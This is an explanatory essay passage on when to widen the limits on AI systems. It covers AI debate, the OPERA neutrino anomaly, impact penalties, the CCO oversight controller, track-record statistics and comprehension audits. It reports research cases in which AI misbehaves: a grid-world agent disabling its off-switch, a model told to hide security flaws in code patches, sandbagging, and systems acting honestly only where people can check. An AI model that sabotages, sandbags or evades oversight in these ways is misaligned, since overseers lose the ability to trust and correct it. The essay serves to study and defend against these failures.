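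This is another reason to prefer marks that the model can't improve by writing well. A model can learn to sound careful, but its wording has no effect on whether a blood test reads 1.9.

Even true statements can steer a reader. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater wins with accurate evidence. But the evidence it picks also suggests that maintenance was neglected, which nobody asked it to settle. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes away with a view about who is to blame.

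They analyse a version in which the debater reports a long series of probabilities and an opponent can challenge any that is too far off. Suppose the debater shifts every report in the direction it favours by an amount Δ that is too small to challenge. Under certain assumptions, the information that T reports convey about the hidden question still grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until there is nothing left to reveal. A debater that halves its shift can compensate by making four times as many reports.

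Holland and colleagues suggest also letting the opponent challenge the average error over many reports. Averaging mostly cancels random errors but not a steady bias, so an average over 100 reports can expose a bias about a tenth as large as a single report can. This makes more work for the judge and guards only against persistent bias. The result concerns how much information gets through, and they did not test whether it changes anyone's mind.

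The dosing system could mislead in the same way, using only true statements, by describing three patients who recovered on high doses and leaving out others who didn't. Fixing the contents of a mark in advance makes this harder, because a system that must report all 40 earlier cases can't choose the best three. It can still choose how to word the explanation of the novelty, so that part deserves the most suspicion.

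### The neutrinos that seemed too fast

Physicists gave a good example of a marked claim in September 2011. The OPERA experiment, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, detected neutrinos sent from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The physicists stated uncertainties of 6.9 nanoseconds for statistics and 7.4 for the equipment, or about 10 combined, so the gap was about six times the uncertainty.

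Nearly everything known about physics suggested that the measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light was a mistake. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, though at much lower energies. A novelty filter would have blocked the result. The team could have kept quiet until it found the fault, or announced that Einstein was wrong.

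The OPERA collaboration published its measurement of neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light as an anomaly. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* describes the checks, which had fixed the distance to within 20 cm and the flight time to within 10 nanoseconds, and calls for independent measurements. The paper warned of "possible still unknown systematic effects" and, as Physics Today's *National newspapers react to claim that neutrinos move faster than light* (2011) shows, deliberately offered no theoretical interpretation. Press coverage also conveyed the uncertainty. The *New York Times* opened with "Roll over, Einstein?" but added that the result came with an enormous "if".

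In November, the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of particles and got the same answer. This ruled out one kind of error, but the repeat used the same cable and clock. In December, the team measured the delay in an 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the time signal underground. A badly connected cable had made the delay 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007, so the neutrinos looked early. The experiment's main clock also ran fast, which made them look late by up to 74 nanoseconds, depending on when they arrived. Together, the two faults explained the anomaly.

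Other detectors confirmed this. Particles from cosmic rays sometimes pass through OPERA and then through LVD, a detector about 160 m away. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports that the time difference between the two detectors jumped in August 2008 and returned to normal when the team fixed the cable. In March 2012 ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, announced that seven neutrinos had travelled at the speed of light. Those seven were better evidence than OPERA's 15,000 because they didn't depend on the faulty equipment. In OPERA's corrected result, the neutrinos arrive 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would, which is within the uncertainty.

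The release had drawbacks. *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* (Reich, 2012) reports that it set off a rush of theoretical papers, and that the physicist Matthew Strassler asked why the team hadn't made the decisive checks first. His criticism is fair. Measuring the delay in a fibre again is a small task when the result would overturn relativity, and the team's careful error bars could not cover a fault that nobody knew about. But the team had accurately described the result as an unexplained measurement, and it identified both faults within five months.

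Antonio Ereditato, who led the collaboration, defended releasing an "uncomfortable" result so that others could examine it. After months of internal tension and leaks, a majority of the collaboration's board voted no confidence in Ereditato and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero. The vote fell short of the two-thirds needed to remove them, but both resigned in March 2012. Their experience may make the next team less willing to report a result that looks impossible.

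## When should an envelope be widened?

Marking a claim lets people use it without widening the envelope. But if many marked claims turn out to be right, the envelope is probably too narrow, and someone has to decide how far to widen it. The simplest approach is to start with a very narrow envelope and widen it until the system becomes useful.

### Penalizing changes in what an agent can do

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed a penalty that can be loosened in this way. They were concerned with agents whose designers have given them slightly wrong goals. Designers can correct the goal of a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but if it breaks an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. A broken machine gets in the way of almost any goal the designers might have. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many other goals will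 therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody knows yet what that is.

Their method, attainable utility preservation, compares each action a with doing nothing:

penalty(a) = sum over all other goals i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|,

where Qᵢ(a) is the most reward the agent could expect to earn on goal i after taking action a. The agent then maximizes

reward − λ × penalty(a) / (sum of all Qᵢ(nothing)).

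Suppose a robot that does nothing can still earn 10, 10 and 20 on three other goals, and a shortcut would change these to 10, 4 and 22. The penalty is the total change, 0 + 6 + 2 = 8, and the original values sum to 40. With λ at 0.5, the shortcut lowers the robot's reward by 0.5 × 8/40 = 0.1.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent about to be switched off can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch increases what it can achieve on nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not count this increase.

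Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent could cause side effects such as permanently pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. They generated the other goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. An agent that planned nine steps ahead got the best outcome in all five worlds. A simpler version that looked only one step ahead disabled its off-switch, because doing so changed little until the moment of shutdown.

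The penalty for side effects is weighted by λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, and when λ was very small, side effects returned. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough. A designer who does this learns when the agent becomes useful, but not how often it does harm at that setting. The agent is also penalized for good changes, so an invention that makes many goals easier is penalized as much as an accident that makes them harder by the same amount.

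### Adjusting the limit after each mistake

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the penalty but let observed mistakes set λ. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), several overseers score each action, and Δ adds up how far their scores differ from those for a safe baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing:

Δ(a) = sum over all overseers i of |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.

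The system picks the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where U(a) is how useful the system thinks the action is. Someone then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and λ changes to

λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the target loss rate and η is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, a violation (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and a safe step lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. It therefore takes 19 safe steps to undo one violation.

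Here is how λ might affect a coding system that has written three patches for the same bug:

| Patch | U | Δ | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (baseline) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Thorough | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The system chooses the thorough patch while λ is below 0.2, the moderate one from there to 0.6, and the minimal one above that. If λ starts at zero and the first three thorough patches all contain violations, λ rises to 0.285 and the system switches to moderate patches. After 18 safe ones, λ has fallen to 0.195 and the system tries a thorough patch again. If thorough patches always contain violations, this cycle repeats forever, and the system keeps committing the one violation in every 20 steps that the target allows.

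The update rule comes from *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), which presents a way to control decisions directly instead of putting error bars on predictions. In one of its examples, a robot crosses a busy area, and the rule adjusts how strongly the robot avoids people to keep its average distance from the nearest person at two metres or more.

### What the guarantee requires

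Let λ̄ be the level at which the system always chooses the baseline, and λ₀ the starting level. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first n actions is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/n.

If every bug resembled the one above, λ̄ would be 0.6 and the bound would be 5% + 7/n, which is 12% after 100 actions and 5.7% after 1,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

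It requires the decision rule to be "eventually safe", meaning that if λ stays high enough for some fixed number of steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than the target. Lekeufack and colleagues point out that such a setting may not exist and that finding one takes knowledge of the field. CCO gets one by assuming that the baseline never causes a loss and that the overseers score every other action differently from it. In medicine, leaving a patient on the current dose may be harmful, so it may not qualify as a baseline. If the overseers can't tell a harmful action from the baseline, Δ is zero and no value of λ will block that action.

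### Results on code and games

SWE-bench is a set of real programming problems from GitHub. Overman and Bayati had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a minimal, a moderate and a thorough patch for each of 300 problems. In about half the cases, they secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. Each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

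For comparison, the last column below uses the published results to show how many problems a weighted coin toss between the minimal and thorough patches would solve at the same rate of flaws.

| Setting | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved | Solved by a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
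| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rate followed the target closely, as the theory predicts, but the system solved barely more problems than the coin toss would. The controller sets the amount of risk, but the choice of which patches to risk accepting depends on the overseers, and they were apparently not very good at telling sound patches from sabotaged ones.

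An earlier version of the experiment gives a rough count of the false rejections. Overman and Bayati planted flaws in about 30% of cases. At a target of 5%, CCO blocked 79% of the flawed patches, but it fell back on the baseline for 66% of all problems. So in at least 43% of problems, it fell back on the baseline even though no patch contained a planted flaw.

The formula may be partly responsible, because Δ counts differences in both directions. A patch that the overseers rate much safer than the baseline gets the same penalty as one they rate much more dangerous. Turner and colleagues needed this symmetry to stop an agent from avoiding shutdown. It makes less sense for safety ratings, because it would penalize a discovery even if every overseer admired it.

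MACHIAVELLI is a collection of text adventure games in which researchers count ethical violations such as theft and betrayal. In one game, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% gave violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. At the 15% target, the system scored as well as it did without oversight. In a second game, the same target gave a violation rate of 12.0% but lowered the score by about a fifth.

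The controller's main advantage is that it adapts. In a run with a target flaw rate of 5%, the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through. During the bad period, the flaw rate was 6.1% under CCO and 18.2% under a majority vote with an adjustable threshold. In a grid world where the danger varied with the seasons, an agent with a fixed λ stood still for up to 33 steps at a time in the safe season, while Overman and Bayati's agent became less cautious and explored nearly twice as many cells.

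### When nobody sees the loss

These experiments made losses easy to observe. The researchers knew which patches contained a planted flaw, and a language model labelled the violations in the games. People who use an answer they can't verify may never find out that it was wrong.

If reviewers miss half of all violations at random, the controller holds the observed rate near 5% and the true rate ends up near 10%. If they miss all of them, every step looks safe, and in the patch example λ would fall from 0.6 to zero in 120 steps, removing the limit. The basic algorithm also lets λ go below zero, which would reward the system for choosing actions that the overseers score differently from the baseline. The SWE-bench experiment had a floor that prevented this.

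Delay is a milder problem. If losses come to light at most D steps late, the bound after n steps rises by D/n. For example, if doctors notice a side effect up to 500 prescriptions late, the bound after 1,000 prescriptions is 50 percentage points higher. Random errors in observing losses average out over time, but a consistent bias doesn't.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many real settings the true answer is rarely available, or comes from a judge who may be wrong. At a minimum, a designer shouldn't count an unchecked answer as a safe one. The designer could leave λ unchanged until someone has checked the answer, and could have people check a random sample so that the observed losses are representative.

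### What 300 correct answers show

Such a sample also builds up a track record. If a system gets n checked answers right without an error, the highest error rate consistent with this at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for side effects in small medical trials. For 300 answers it gives 0.99%. A system that was wrong 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 questions without a mistake. Medical researchers often use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the limit at 3/n.

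A clean record is only as reliable as the checking behind it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no harm doesn't prove there was none, and advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If checkers would notice only half of all errors, 300 clean answers support an error rate under 2%, rather than the 1% they would support if checkers caught every error.

The record also has to include enough answers from outside the current envelope. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, where n is the size of the subgroup. If only 20 of the 300 answers fell outside the envelope, the record is consistent with an error rate of up to 14% on answers like those.

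The release rule shows how long a record has to be, because it sets the highest error rate at which releasing answers is still worthwhile:

| Harm of a wrong answer, relative to the value of a right one | Highest acceptable error rate | Checked answers needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 5 |
| 9 times | 10% | 29 |
| 99 times | 1% | 299 |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

A record with one error can still be good enough, since 473 answers with a single error support the same 1% limit. But a passing record is not reliable evidence if the developer kept testing until a system passed. If a developer tests 20 systems that are each wrong 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one answers 300 questions without a mistake.

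### Extending trust beyond what people can check

A track record can't include questions that nobody can check. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses how to go beyond this limit and distinguishes two kinds of reason for trusting an output. One comes from examining the output itself, as when engineers test a solar cell and find that it works. The other comes from the process that produced it, as when they trust a company because its earlier solar cells worked. The first kind becomes harder to get as AI systems get better at deceiving people or move into fields that people can't follow.

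Carlsmith calls the remedy epistemic bootstrapping. People use what they can check themselves to establish that certain AI tools are reliable, then use those tools to check what they couldn't check before, and so on. At each stage, the reasons for trusting the checker must be independent of the reasons for trusting the system it checks, just as an auditor paid by the solar company adds little to the company's own word. Errors can also accumulate over many stages. If each of ten extensions of trust has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%.

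Carlsmith gives an example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check answers at the first two levels but not the third. They train a system on level 1 and find that it also does well on level 2. This is some reason to expect good answers on level 3, and research on weak-to-strong generalization examines whether such expectations hold. But the argument fails if the system can detect which problems people can check and behaves differently on the others. Such a system could have the same record on levels 1 and 2 as an honest one, however long the record.

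Bootstrapping also needs a sound first stage, which depends on what Carlsmith calls the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. The hypothesis is that if people can check whether a capable model has done a task well, they can usually train it to do so by rewarding good results. If this is false, a model whose job is to find errors in other systems' work might deliberately leave some unreported, even errors that people could have confirmed.

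Carlsmith thinks the hypothesis may well hold for a very wide range of tasks but doubts that it holds for all of them. A model could avoid trying the good approach during training, which would leave no good attempts to reward. Carlsmith is not convinced that the risk of being caught would deter models from doing this, especially systems much more intelligent than people.

People may not notice when bootstrapping has gone wrong. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a risk of "trust lock-in", in which people come to rely on untrustworthy tools that keep recommending themselves. This is a reason to keep some checks that don't depend on AI, even after they become slower and more expensive than those that do.

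Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people, with help from AI, could recognize many of the things they most want, such as a working cancer cure or solar cell, by the standards they already use. They would still have to rule out faked data and tampering with the instruments. They could do that by keeping some instruments out of training and checking whether they agree with the rest.

### Auditing the people instead of the answers

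In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, proposed a limit based on what people understand. It is meant for leading AI companies. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, AI now writes at least three quarters of new code. They also found that by June 2026, human reviewers of open-source AI projects wrote only 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 for code with traces of AI use, and 46% as many for other code.

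In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research and study it without telling the team. They then call the team to a meeting at short notice. The meeting might last 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. The team can't use AI to answer questions. At least one team member has to show a thorough understanding of each important part of the design, the code and the research process. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge.

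If the team fails, it must stop developing that work, and the company must pause releases that depend on it until the team has fixed the problem. If failures recur, the unit loses its permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw earlier releases. Individuals don't face discipline, because fear would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

The number of audits needed can be calculated the same way as the 300 answers. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If 5% would fail, 45 audits have a 90% chance. For a pilot, Bodkin and colleagues suggest 22 audits by two full-time auditors over three months. They estimate that this would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting training the auditors and giving them access.

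That is a small expense for a large AI company, but 22 passes would show only that the failure rate is probably below 13%. Showing that it is probably below 1% would take 299 passes and, at the same number of hours per audit, about 13,600 auditor hours. Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if a pilot found no gaps, the staff might have understood their work or the audits might have been ineffective.

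A team can also clearly explain a mistaken design, and the proposed grading doesn't count errors of scientific judgement as failures. For discoveries, it matters more that a result can be correct without being understood. A similar rule in mathematics would have held back the Riemann proof, which computers had verified but nobody understood. Requiring comprehension makes most sense where there is no certificate of correctness, as with most AI research code.

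### Starting with what can be undone

The four approaches use different evidence, so a designer can combine them:

| Approach | What allows more freedom | What takes it away | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering λ by hand | The agent isn't useful yet | The designer notices harm | No target for how much harm is acceptable |
| CCO | Steps without an observed loss | Each observed loss | Treats hidden losses as safe steps |
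| Track record | Enough correct answers of the same kind | Errors | Doesn't cover other kinds of question |
| Comprehension audits | The team can explain its work | The team can't explain it | Doesn't test whether the work is right |

Whatever the evidence, it makes sense to widen the envelope first for actions that people can undo. A mistake then does little harm, so a short track record is enough, and each action adds to it. The hospital dosing system could begin by suggesting blood tests. Once the tests have supported enough of its estimates, it could recommend unusual doses for a doctor to approve. Later it could adjust doses by itself in small steps, with a blood test after each. Permission to give a single large dose on its own would come last, if at all.

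Each stage needs its own count, because blood tests can show that the system estimates drug levels well but not whether a high level damages a patient's hearing. The designer should also judge reversibility over a whole sequence of actions, because small steps can add up to a permanent change. The grid-world agent that looked only one step ahead failed to do this with its off-switch.

An AI should also gain freedom more slowly than it loses it. CCO works this way, and the difference grows as the target gets stricter. At a target of 1%, it takes 99 safe steps to undo one violation. Some other proposals that Bodkin and colleagues review, such as a compulsory delay before a company uses a new model for AI research, don't rely on a record. A delay gives hidden losses time to surface, but it helps only if somebody is looking for them.

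### Limits that a good record shouldn't move

There is a strong case for ignoring the record when an action could do irreparable damage. A loss rate is the wrong measure for such actions, and Overman and Bayati accept this, describing CCO as poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. A target of 5% allows one violation in 20. A target of zero avoids that, but safe steps no longer lower λ, so the limit can only tighten.

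A longer record doesn't solve the problem. If a wrong action does a million times as much harm as a right one does good, justifying it takes about three million clean cases, and a single failure while collecting them may be the catastrophe. Carlsmith similarly argues that people can't verify the safety of such an action by waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens. A system whose goal was to have its limits removed would also have a strong incentive to produce a perfect record first.

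One candidate for a fixed limit is that an AI system may replicate or upgrade itself only with people's express approval and help, as the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed in its 2024 consensus statement. Bodkin and colleagues want developers to follow this limit unless someone can make a strong safety case, meaning a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe. Good behaviour alone would therefore not justify relaxing the limit, but better evidence could, such as evidence from a new way to check what a modified system will do.

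A fixed limit will block some actions that would have turned out well, and nobody will learn which ones. Less is lost if the limit covers only a few actions, defined by their consequences rather than their unfamiliarity, and does not restrict what the system may claim. For example, a system that may not change its own training can still propose a change, explain it and suggest an experiment to test it.
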